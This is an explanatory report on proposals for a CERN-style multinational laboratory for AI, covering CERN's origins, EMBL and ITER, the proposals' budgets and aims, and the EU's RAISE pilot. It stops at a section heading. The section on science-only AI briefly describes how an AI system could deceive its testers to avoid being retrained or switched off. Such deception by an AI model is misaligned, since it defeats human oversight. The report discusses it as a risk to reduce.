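# Proposals for a CERN-style multinational laboratory for scientific AI

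## What is a CERN-style laboratory, and what would science-only AI be?

A CERN-style laboratory for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed research centre that several governments would create by treaty, own jointly and fund. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that was formally established in 1954. Researchers, advisers and politicians have called for an AI counterpart since 2017. Some want a shared computing centre or a public rival to the big AI companies, while others want the laboratory to work only on scientific problems.

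### What CERN's founders were trying to fix

In the late 1940s physics began to need accelerators that no university could afford. An accelerator drives particles to very high energies and smashes them into a target so that physicists can study what comes out. Reaching higher energies takes bigger and more expensive machines. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who had helped to plan CERN, dated the problem to 1947, when a new accelerator in California began producing discoveries. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), he wrote that by about 1950 no single European nation had shown any willingness to pay for a place at the front of the field. Later accounts make a slightly stronger claim. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes research on a scale that no one country could afford.

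According to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, the founders wanted to stop a brain drain of physicists to America that had begun during the war, and to give postwar Europe something to unite around. Politicians still like this story. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of science, calls it "the foundational myth of European science diplomacy" in its subtitle.

Governments would pay for atomic research, but they wanted to keep it secret and national. According to Kowarski, the founders therefore chose high-energy physics, a "close but distinct neighbour" of uranium fission whose successes might still help the national programmes. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

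Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, emphasize a different motive for founding CERN. They say the twelve founding states needed control of atomic technology because Europe would never be independent without it. Kowarski's account allows for that motive, but it also shows how the founders kept CERN's research separate from it. CERN's civilian character depended on their choice of subject as well as on a promise, since high-energy protons were of little direct use to an army. The hard question for any science-only version is whether AI has a comparable subject, close to what governments want but still separate from it.

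### Treaty laboratories and their relatives

CERN is a treaty laboratory, a research organisation that several states create by treaty, own jointly and fund with public money. It has its own legal personality, buildings and staff, and a council of member states steers it. The staff work for the organisation, and CERN's convention bars them from seeking or taking instructions from any government.

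A grant programme, by contrast, pays researchers to work on a specific project at their own universities, usually for a few years. When the grant ends, the funders own nothing jointly. This is Hoos and Irgens's main complaint about the European Commission, which has described two of its initiatives as "akin to a CERN for AI". One is a series of supercomputers across Europe. The other, on their reading, is largely a set of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

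A national laboratory has buildings and permanent staff, but one government owns it and sets its course. One example is Brookhaven in the United States, where physicists invented the focusing method that CERN used in its first large accelerator. Kowarski records proposals to build CERN around an existing institution, notably the one in Copenhagen where Niels Bohr worked. The planners chose an entirely new site and administration, partly to stress that the effort was multinational.

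People often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) alongside CERN. The IAEA is mainly an inspection body, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Chatham House treats it as a separate model for AI, and notes that CERN has historically done fundamental science instead of writing technical standards. An "IAEA for AI" would have powers over what other people build, whereas a treaty laboratory has no such powers, so a company or state that stayed outside it could carry on as before.

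### CERN, EMBL and ITER

CERN's members share one set of machines on one site. Twelve states signed its founding convention in July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. By then the provisional organisation had 120 staff and had started digging. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is the largest accelerator in the world. CERN has about 3,700 employees and more than 12,400 visiting scientists, who work for institutions in over 80 countries. CERN's *Our Stakeholders* lists 25 member states and 11 associates. CERN spent 1,398 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), and member states' contributions made up about 85 per cent of its income.

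The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) applied CERN's legal model to a science that does not centre on a giant machine. Governments modelled its founding agreement on CERN's convention and signed it at CERN on 10 May 1973, according to Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973). As with CERN, the motive was to redress the balance in a field that the United States dominated, and prominent scientists wanted a similar centre to do so, according to *EMBL*, from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT. Ten states founded the laboratory in 1974. Its tasks under the agreement, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series (2007), are fundamental research, advanced instruments and advanced teaching. The headquarters are in Heidelberg, but outstations were planned from the start in Hamburg and Grenoble, beside physics laboratories that already had large equipment. EMBL now has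 six sites. It had 29 member states on its fiftieth anniversary, according to EMBL (2024), and personnel equivalent to 1,990 full-time posts in 2025, including students, according to its *Annual Report*.

ITER, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, is a fusion experiment under construction in the south of France. Its members signed the founding agreement in 2006. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists seven members: the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Because the EU counts as one member, more than thirty countries take part. Members contribute mostly components, which their own industries make and ship to the site for assembly. ITER shows that rival powers can own a laboratory together, but it is also a standard example of a science project that has overrun its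 budget.

Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single state, a council with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term funding, concentration in one place, and a flow of scientists who visit and then return home. This description of CERN is nearly right. They write that CERN takes only public funding, but its convention lets the director-general accept gifts with no improper conditions attached. The list is too narrow to define this type of laboratory, because EMBL has spread its work over several sites for fifty years. An AI laboratory could follow CERN and build one large computing centre, follow EMBL and set up institutes for different sciences in different countries, or ask each member for chips and data centres, as ITER does for magnets.

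### What an AI laboratory would make

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The model makes a prediction about an example in its data, such as the next word of a sentence or the shape of a protein. An algorithm then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of examples.

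All that arithmetic takes computing power, which people in the field call compute. Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people needed for all of them, and training as the most compute-hungry part of development. For language models there is a handy rule of thumb,

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of words or word-pieces in the data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word-pieces of data needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or roughly a month's work for several thousand specialised chips. This is where the comparison with CERN gets its force. Sastry and colleagues argue that a large computing cluster, like an accelerator, has a high fixed cost that countries could share.

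The comparison with CERN is weaker for the laboratory's output because, unlike the Large Hadron Collider, a trained model can be copied, run and altered by anyone who holds its weights. Sastry and colleagues stress that a trained model is much harder to secure than a building full of chips, and they describe several ways a joint laboratory might share one. It could keep the weights and let outsiders query the model. It could give the weights to licensed bodies in each member country, though doing that securely would be extremely difficult. Or it could publish the weights if the risks looked low enough, perhaps once better models were available. A treaty that copied CERN's duty to publish would push the laboratory towards publishing the weights, or at least start an argument about whether weights count as results.

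The amount of compute the laboratory needs depends on the kind of model it trains. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, typically a large part of the public internet, and can do many kinds of task, including conversation and writing code. A domain model learns from the data of one scientific field. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and several weather models are also of this kind. Sastry and colleagues observe that specialised systems have achieved impressive results with far less compute than the largest general ones. A science laboratory could therefore cost less, but this weakens the analogy with CERN, whose founders pooled their money because the machine was so expensive. If domain models are enough, the case for pooling has to rest more on shared data, staff and openness.

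### Science-only AI, strictly and loosely

In the strict sense, science-only AI is AI that developers build for scientific and engineering problems and deliberately prevent from modelling people or itself. Modelling something here means having the kind of information that allows predictions about it.

Some AI safety researchers like the idea because a system trained only on science would be less able to deceive people. To deceive someone, a system needs a picture of what that person believes and what would change their mind. To deceive its testers, it must also represent that it is an AI system, that it is being tested, and that a bad result might lead the testers to retrain it or switch it off. A system that has learned about proteins, alloys and fluid flow, but has never processed a sentence about human motives or AI companies, lacks most of this material. It could still have dangerous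 faults, but it would have fewer ways to hide them by manipulating the people in charge.

Training an AI only on scientific data would reduce the risk that it manipulates or deceives people, but might not eliminate it, because a capable enough system might infer something about its makers from the data they chose to give it. The restriction also doesn't prevent misuse. A model that is good at designing molecules can design poisonous ones if a person asks for them, even if it doesn't understand people. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that the compute controls they propose could miss narrow models that are cheap to train and have dangerous capabilities.

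Strict science-only AI also differs from a domain model, which covers one scientific field. A model trained on psychiatric records is a domain model, but it does not meet the strict definition because its training data is full of information about people. A system covering physics, chemistry and engineering could still meet the definition if its developers had kept information about human behaviour and AI itself out of its training.

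Most proposals for a laboratory use "AI for science" more loosely, to mean AI that scientists use. By this definition, a chatbot that writes a biologist's analysis code counts, whatever else it has learned. CERN already uses AI this way. Its physicists apply machine learning to old collision data to get new results, and its computing department has joined a European project that will use AI to manage the far larger quantities of data expected from the upgraded collider. A model trained only on collision records would learn nothing about people, but that would be incidental, and no rule would stop CERN from using a general-purpose model next year.

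### Four projects with one name

The phrase "CERN for AI" settles none of this. Sastry and colleagues, surveying the idea in 2024, found that it could stand for at least four projects:

- a computing centre open to any large research project in AI;
- a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most advanced models itself, safely and for widely shared benefit;
- a "CERN for AI for Good", which would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research;
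- a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how AI systems behave and how to control them.

The plain computing centre is the closest to CERN in form, because outside scientists would bring their experiments to a shared machine. The centre would not restrict what they trained on it. The frontier version is almost the opposite of science-only AI, since the most advanced models are general-purpose and contain a great deal of information about people. It also has the highest stakes. Sastry and colleagues suggest that an international project might have more legitimacy than a company and could pause if a member raised a safety concern. They also warn that it could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government might use it to monopolise the technology.

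Chatham House, which examines the idea of a safety laboratory at length, expects that it would need privileged access to the systems of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because it would be unlikely to control the most capable models itself. The "AI for Good" project is closest in purpose to a scientific laboratory, but it is defined by what people do with the AI, so a general-purpose model that helped with cancer research would qualify.

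Kowarski put CERN's ambitious and sharply defined objective first among the reasons it got going so quickly. He thought a huge machine stimulates a certain type of active mind more than worthy but vaguer aims do. The objective was definite enough to write into the treaty, which specifies a proton synchrotron of more than ten billion electronvolts and a smaller accelerator of 600 million. Each of the four AI projects would need a different clause in place of the one describing the accelerators. For a science-only laboratory in the strict sense, that clause would also have to state what its systems must not learn.

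## Who has called for a multinational AI laboratory, and what did each want it to do?

Most of the people behind the best-known proposals want the laboratory to build general-purpose models, and even the two groups that put science first leave room for them. Nearly all worry that a few private companies now control the field, and think that governments acting alone can do little about it. None of the proposals explicitly limits what the laboratory's systems may learn.

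### Two proposals that put science first

The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel of seven academics, produced the nearest thing to an official plan. Its report, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*, presented on 15 April 2024, recommends a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, and Iliana Ivanova, the research commissioner, had asked for the advice. The advisers feared that commercial AI, particularly large language models, could monopolise innovation and unfairly appropriate scientists' work.

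EDIRAS would offer computing power, cloud services, curated datasets, access to experts from other disciplines, and a unit that sets research standards and trains people. It would serve scientists at publicly funded universities and non-profit institutes across the EU. A companion body, the European AI in Science Council, would award flexible grants.

The advisers wanted EDIRAS to help researchers with whatever they were already studying, especially in fields that make little use of AI, rather than pursue a single flagship objective. It would therefore lack the clearly defined objective that Kowarski credited for CERN's quick start. That makes sense for a service to scientists, but it gives politicians no specific result to look forward to.

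The advisers named no budget. Nicole Grobert, the nanomaterials professor who chaired the group, said that was for the Commission to decide, according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024). A Commission source thought the most likely path was a pilot inside the existing research fund, with a larger version from 2028. The Commission has since taken roughly that path with RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science.

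EDIRAS is for AI in science only in the looser sense. The advisers wanted public money for "scientific large language models" and AI research assistants. They also wanted the institute to serve the social sciences and humanities, and listed social cohesion among its priority subjects. A model that helps with these subjects has to contain a lot of information about people. To address misuse, the advisers asked for tools to monitor and report things like bioweapon development, but they did not propose limiting the information the models contain.

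The other science-first proposal came from physicists and mathematicians. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Pierluigi Contucci of the University of Bologna organised a round table there on 9 October 2025. In *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, Contucci, Parisi and colleagues (2025) ask European institutions for a centre that would be "a scientific and cultural initiative" and not an industrial facility. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the manifesto.

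They want to study AI itself. They compare the theory they hope for with thermodynamics, which explained the steam engine and helped engineers improve it. A small permanent staff would work with fellows and visitors at a physical hub, and the centre would add computing power in modules. The manifesto doesn't specify a budget or member states. The petition containing it is addressed to the leaders of Britain and Switzerland, among others, so the organisers were probably not thinking only of the EU.

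This centre would make the science of AI its main subject, whereas a strict science-only laboratory would keep its systems away from information about AI. The manifesto's research directions include systems that "reason or self-improve" and new generations of language models that need less data and compute.

The manifesto also involves industry more than its opening suggests. Unibo Magazine, the University of Bologna's own publication, describes a structure through which the centre and companies could build prototypes together, share intellectual property and get help with start-ups. Contucci and colleagues want a "diversified funding base" to protect the centre's independence, whereas CERN's founders relied on member states for almost all of their funding.

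In 2026 the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, debated the proposal with Anna Maria Bernini, the universities and research minister. Parisi argued that AI research had moved dramatically from public institutions to companies since the first experiments of 2015, and that democratic oversight had declined as a result. The academy's leaders wanted a public centre with open databases and code. Bernini fully supported the idea and promised to promote a research programme of this kind in Brussels. She presented it as a continuation of Italy's "strategic assets", including the Leonardo supercomputer.

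Parisi also said that the work must include a deep study of the human brain, to guide models towards more sophisticated understanding. This suggests that he wasn't trying to keep AI from learning about people, although a model of how neurons work need not be able to predict what a person believes.

### A laboratory for AI research in general

The campaign began in July 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times that he looked "with envy" at physicists and CERN, their laboratory near Geneva. He admired their tightly defined projects and the way they shared results with the world. According to a summary on the blog New Savanna (2017), he argued that university groups were too small to gather the range of talent AI needed, and that industrial laboratories were too focused on short-term results. He thought progress required a new approach that combined raw sensory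 data with explicit models of how the world works.

Marcus proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. He named no members and no budget. For comparison, he mentioned OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff and which he considered tiny. Companies including OpenAI have since taught machines to read, mostly by training ever larger networks on ever more text. Governments took about four years to go from first seriously planning CERN to having a treaty in force. If a laboratory's goal is a particular AI capability, a company could reach it before the member governments finish ratifying the laboratory's treaty.

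The Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, formerly CLAIRE and now CAIRNE, has run the longest campaign. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) dates the launch to 18 June 2018, with the support of 600 researchers. More than 2,100 experts had signed up within ninety days, and nine EU governments eventually backed it. The network wanted a central hub and a ring of national centres, with researchers spending time at the hub before returning home.

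CLAIRE's proposed budget has grown sharply. An early outline put the cost at about ten times that of a FET Flagship, one of the EU's ten-year research programmes worth around €1 billion each, for at least a decade. That is roughly €1 billion a year, which, as the outline says, is close to CERN's budget. On 7 November 2023, CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics laboratories and companies, asked for €100 billion over six years. Their *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts this at €16.7 billion a year, twelve times CERN's budget or a tenth of the EU's. The three-page document gives no breakdown of the cost.

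ChatGPT came out between the two requests, and the goal changed with it. The moonshot's stated aim is to give Europeans "trustworthy European alternatives" to foreign generative AI by 2030, including systems that can safely control robots. EU member states and associated countries, including the UK, would fund it, and Canada, Japan and possibly the United States could join. CLAIRE and euRobotics cite CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus as precedents. The aim is most like that of Airbus, which builds aircraft so that airlines don't have to buy them from Boeing.

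Hoos and Irgens made the same case for the network in February 2026, calling Europe a "technological vassal" of a few American companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had by then adopted the phrase "CERN for AI", but Hoos and Irgens had lost patience with what she meant by it. They now want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found the centre themselves.

*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute, or MAIRI. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended such an institute to Congress in March 2021. The United States and "like-minded" allies would jointly fund and govern MAIRI. It would run its own laboratory for basic and applied research and study how to govern AI.

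The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, would anchor the institute, which would be based at an American university. The white paper's reasons are practical, since a university already has administrators and laboratories. But CERN's planners decided against using an existing host institution partly to keep their laboratory clearly multinational, whereas the white paper says MAIRI would "reinforce" American leadership. Allies would get access to good research but little of the independence that Hoos and Irgens want.

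### Laboratories for the most advanced models

The most detailed budget comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years and break down a central estimate of €31.5 billion. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at €65,000 each. Networking would cost €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment €6.5 billion. Some 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would add €4.5 billion. Energy and other running costs make up the remaining €2.5 billion.

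Hardware and buildings account for nearly four-fifths of the cost. Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips so that the laboratory could compete with leading companies by 2026. In 2024, when they wrote, the EU's public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly of an older generation. Most of the cost comes from the decision to compete in general-purpose AI, so a laboratory with a narrower aim might not need to spend as much.

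Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory's mission to be trustworthy AI, which they describe as an unsolved scientific problem. They don't think Europe can beat American companies by using the same method, so they propose three to ten research programmes that try different ones. These programmes could combine neural networks with logical rules, develop mathematical guarantees that a system will stay within set limits, or study what happens inside a trained model. The laboratory could also train large models like those already on the market, partly to earn income.

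*Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up by the think tank CFG in early 2025, proposes that the initial members be the EU, its close economic partners in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It also calls for the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", which is ambitious because nobody has solved the laboratory's central research problem.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a still wider membership. Its 29 co-authors, who include Bengio and Hoos, address "bridge powers", states with real AI talent and resources but too little of either to build leading models alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In their view, the other states can either rely on American or Chinese systems,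 whose suppliers might cut them off or copy their data, or use less AI and fall behind.

Abecassis and colleagues make a good economic argument for pooling. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so if ten countries train one together, each pays roughly a tenth of what it would pay alone. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users. The group projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, though it advises caution about the method behind these figures. It sets no total budget, but expects the infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars.

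In the blueprint, the partnership's models would protect its members' sovereignty, help their industries and "strengthen their military capabilities". CERN's convention rules out the military purpose. The blueprint treats science mainly as one of the areas where countries with the best general-purpose models could pull ahead. On that view, a government that cares about science should want the most capable general model it can get, and restricting the work to science would defeat the purpose.

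Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more concerned with safety than with any country's position. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), he suggests that companies and countries gradually merge their leading AI projects into one civilian effort. They would start by designing chips and data centres secure enough that even the best-equipped thieves could not steal the models' weights. Next they would pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable systems. Only then would they combine their efforts to scale AI "well beyond human levels of intelligence". Finally, they would distribute the results as weaker models and as solutions to problems in medicine and other fields.

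Brundage puts security and safety first because anything the partners invent before those are in place could be stolen or go wrong. He also argues that one project with a large lead would have room to slow down, unlike companies racing each other. He names no budget and admits that he isn't sure this is the right plan. He is especially unsure about military work, which his definition excludes, though he considers letting the project develop defensive systems.

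*We can prevent AI disaster* goes further in the same direction and proposes a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would have a legal monopoly on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio and Brundage co-wrote, proposes a more modest AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would give leading researchers the compute and access to advanced models they need to study safety.

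Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is sympathetic to this sort of plan. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed the field would collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came near. Here "scientific" describes how people would work on AGI, which is very different from science-only AI.

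### Is science too narrow?

Hoos objected to EDIRAS on the day it appeared. He told Science|Business that he was "thrilled" to see the idea gain ground, but that the advisers had concentrated on using AI to speed up science. He supports that goal but doesn't think it should be the main focus of European AI. He said engineering, manufacturing and public administration also matter a great deal. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* similarly criticises earlier proposals for their narrow focus on science and academia.

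Vestager defended the choice. "Using AI in science is probably one of the best use cases," she said, adding that using it to plan her dinner might not be worth the energy. This did not address Hoos's point, which was about factories and public services. Commission officials had a better answer. Some thought tools for scientists could do far more for European innovation than current chatbots. One argued that the EU should look for niches where it could lead the world instead of copying American language models, and that AI for science was one where it had made a relatively early start.

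The officials' case depends on specialised tools staying valuable as general-purpose models improve. AlphaFold is the obvious example of such a tool, although Science|Business noted some scepticism about how much it will speed up drug discovery. The advisers conceded that there was still no conclusive evidence of AI's effect on research productivity.

Hoos has an interest in the outcome, since he helped to found the network that was asking for €100 billion. He complained that the advisers had not consulted him or a "major part of the AI community". An adviser to the academies that gathered the evidence replied that they had spoken to a member of CLAIRE's extended core team. Hoos's more serious worry was that governments could set up a distributed institute cheaply by renaming what they already had. Grobert promised heavy investment in new infrastructure, but the report had no budget, so she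 could not show where the money would come from.

Even a strict science-only laboratory would meet some of Hoos's objection, because the strict definition includes engineering. A model that designs turbine blades or finds faults in a production line could qualify. The definition excludes public administration, because it is about people, and also the social sciences and humanities, which the advisers were keen to include. A government could accept Hoos's case for industry and still keep the restriction, as long as it left out work that depends on understanding people. Hoos would probably not be satisfied, since Europe would still have to buy its general-purpose models from someone else.

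### Would it distract governments from binding rules?

Some campaigners for international limits on AI think a multinational laboratory is a distraction. They want red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and an inspectorate to enforce them. They argue that a lack of enforcement and political will is holding back AI safety, and that more research won't fix this. They expect that governments would realistically fund only a new laboratory, which would try to catch up with the leading companies but stay two or three generations behind, giving them no reason to slow down. Merging those companies and pausing development might make everyone safer, but their chief executives are unlikely to agree. The campaigners conclude that if the danger is only months or years away, governments should spend their limited time on a treaty.

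The campaigners have some momentum. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and several of their chief executives have since called for international oversight. The campaigners also argue from history that rules come before institutions. The ozone treaties fit this pattern fairly well, but the nuclear example doesn't, because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps enforce.

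Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), would put research before regulation, and criticises a US Senate group's plans for neglecting investment in research on AI risks. It may also be possible to do both at once. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) presents a scheme in which only countries that accept verifiable safety rules could import large numbers of AI chips. A joint laboratory would train the most advanced models and share them under the inspectors' supervision. Unlike a treaty made up only of prohibitions, this scheme would give countries a positive reason to submit to inspection.

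Much of the distraction argument does not apply to a science-only laboratory. It is aimed at people who present a CERN for AI as a way to make advanced AI safe, whereas a laboratory for proteins and alloys can be justified by its science. It would also matter little to a materials scientist if the laboratory's models were two generations behind in conversation, provided they were good at materials. And governments have set up both a shared laboratory and international oversight before, founding CERN and the IAEA within three years of each other.

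The argument does apply if supporters present the laboratory as a safety measure. Its own systems, however safe, would have no effect on those that companies build elsewhere. Ministers could point to the laboratory when asked about binding limits, which is what the campaigners fear. At €100 billion it could also compete with an inspectorate for money and experts, though EDIRAS, as a pilot within an existing fund, could hardly do so.

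A science-only laboratory might make red lines easier to accept. Governments hesitate to restrict general-purpose AI partly because they hope it will produce new medicines and cleaner energy. If restricted systems could deliver a good share of those benefits, governments would give up less by agreeing to limits on the rest. This depends on how much the restricted systems could do, which none of the proposals estimates. The laboratory would also need its own red line limiting what its systems may learn. Existing law wouldn't provide one, since EU lawmakers exempted AI systems used only for research from the AI Act.

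### The proposals side by side

EDIRAS comes closest in purpose to a science-only laboratory. To meet the strict definition, it would have to drop its general scientific language models and most of its work in the social sciences and humanities. Most of the other proposals aim mainly to build a general-purpose model, so the same restriction would leave little of their original plans.

| Proposal | Date | Main aim | Intended members | Budget | Why it is not science-only in the strict sense |
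|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, New York Times | July 2017 | Teach machines to read | International, none named | None given | Reading covers everything people write about |
| Stanford HAI (MAIRI) | May 2022 | Joint AI research that promotes democratic values | United States and like-minded allies | Shared by members | Covers AI research of all kinds |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics | November 2023, campaign since 2018 | European alternatives to foreign generative AI | EU and associated states; perhaps Canada, Japan, United States | €100 billion over six years | Builds general-purpose models |
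| Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (EDIRAS) | April 2024 | Help scientists in every field to use AI | EU | None given | Includes language models, social sciences and humanities |
| Juijn and colleagues | 2024 | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | EU/EEA, UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Builds general-purpose models |
| Brundage | 2024 | Take AI safely beyond human level | A growing group of companies and countries | None given | Builds the most general systems possible |
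| Contucci and colleagues | October 2025 | Understand AI and find new kinds of model | European, no states named | None given | Studies AI itself, including language models |
| Abecassis and colleagues | November 2025 | Leading models for sovereignty, growth and security | Bridge powers | No total; tens of billions for infrastructure | Builds general-purpose models, with military benefits |

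## Does anything like it already exist?

No treaty laboratory devoted to scientific AI exists yet. The European Commission has responded to calls for one with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which so far consists mostly of research grants. Some older treaty organisations have gone further in practice. CERN and EMBL both work with AI companies on scientific models, and the European weather centre has built its own model.

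### From a pledge to a pilot

Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, while she was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. The Commission published the details fifteen months later in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), and commissioners launched a pilot of the project, called RAISE, in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. Science|Business (2025) described RAISE as the way the Commission intends to keep her promise.

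RAISE is a "virtual institute" that links existing laboratories and has no site of its own. It aims to help scientists in every field use AI, as the Commission's advisers had wanted EDIRAS to do, and to advance research on AI itself, the subject of Contucci and colleagues' manifesto.

The European Science Foundation (ESF) coordinates SCIANCE, a €3 million project that is doing the groundwork for RAISE. Work began on 13 January 2026. ESF's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) lists five pilot fields: fundamental physics and astronomy, materials science, life science, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. SCIANCE has also recruited experts for ten working groups, who will help write a research agenda for RAISE, according to the University of Siena's *Call for Experts* (2026).

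The last of the five fields puts RAISE as a whole outside the strict definition of science-only AI, as it did with EDIRAS. The Commission has not proposed limits on what any RAISE model may learn. A network working on alloys or batteries might still happen to produce a model that meets the definition.

Progress on RAISE has been slow. The Commission planned to appoint an academic advisory board by the end of 2025 but did not ask for applicants until June 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) records. The board will have 10 to 15 members, and applications closed on 4 September. At a summit in Dublin on 15 October, the Commission launched three websites for RAISE and a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge support. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes one of the websites, which gathers information about AI projects,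 data and computing power for researchers.

### Where the money goes

The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) assigns €75 million to research networks and doctoral training, which leaves €32 million for automated laboratories. Two of the networks and the doctoral training have published budgets that total about €58 million. The other €17 million or so of the €75 million probably pays for a third network, which will study AI itself.

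| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science network | €15 million | Joint research, shared data and models |
| Agriculture and pollution network | €12.8 million | The same, for these two fields |
| Doctoral networks | €30 million | Training PhD students to use AI in any discipline |
| Automated laboratories | €32 million | Automated experiments in materials and food research |
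| Network for research on AI | About €17 million (inferred) | Basic research by leading AI institutes |
| **Pilot total** | **€107 million** | |
| Scientific foundation models | €30 million, separate | Models that scientists can adapt to many tasks in one field |
| SCIANCE | €3 million, separate | Coordination and a research agenda |
| Computing time | Up to €600 million, separate | Access to planned AI computing centres |

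Spread over the programme's two years, €107 million is less than 4 per cent of CERN's annual spending. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small". After three sessions on RAISE in Copenhagen, he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". University leaders at the event were less critical of the plan but also wanted much more money for the full version.

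The grants will also take a long time to reach laboratories. Applications for the materials and agriculture networks closed in April 2026, and the deadline for the doctoral networks is 24 November (Scottish Enterprise, 2026). Science|Business warned that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at EMBL, pointed out that Horizon Europe projects running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out and had little freedom to change them. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, has said she wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

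The more substantial sum is the €600 million for computing, which would pay for scientists and start-ups to use AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU, national governments and companies plan to build together. At Juijn and colleagues' 2024 prices, excluding staff, it would cover roughly 4,400 Nvidia superchips for three years. That is enough to train many domain models, but only about 2 per cent of the computing they wanted for a general-purpose laboratory.

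But the gigafactories must be built first. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the plan had stalled. Von der Leyen said at the Dublin summit that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the €30–35 billion proposal, estimated in *The RAISE trilemma* that member states and businesses, rather than the Commission, would allocate at least 83 per cent of the gigafactories' computing power.

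The Commission wants to expand RAISE under the EU's 2028–2034 budget, with contributions from member states and companies. It hopes to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion. It also wants to double funding for AI in science by 2028, from about €0.7 billion in 2025. It has not said how much of the increase would go to RAISE. Every member government has to agree to the EU's long-term budget, and the European Parliament has to consent.

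The same plans include a "moonshot" on the next generation of AI. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's AI in science unit, said it would go beyond large language models to "physics based, or science-based AI". Of the Commission's plans, this sounds the most like science-only AI, but Stirbat was describing the technical approach he thinks will work best. A physics-based system could still learn about people if its developers found that useful.

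### Why the Commission chose a network

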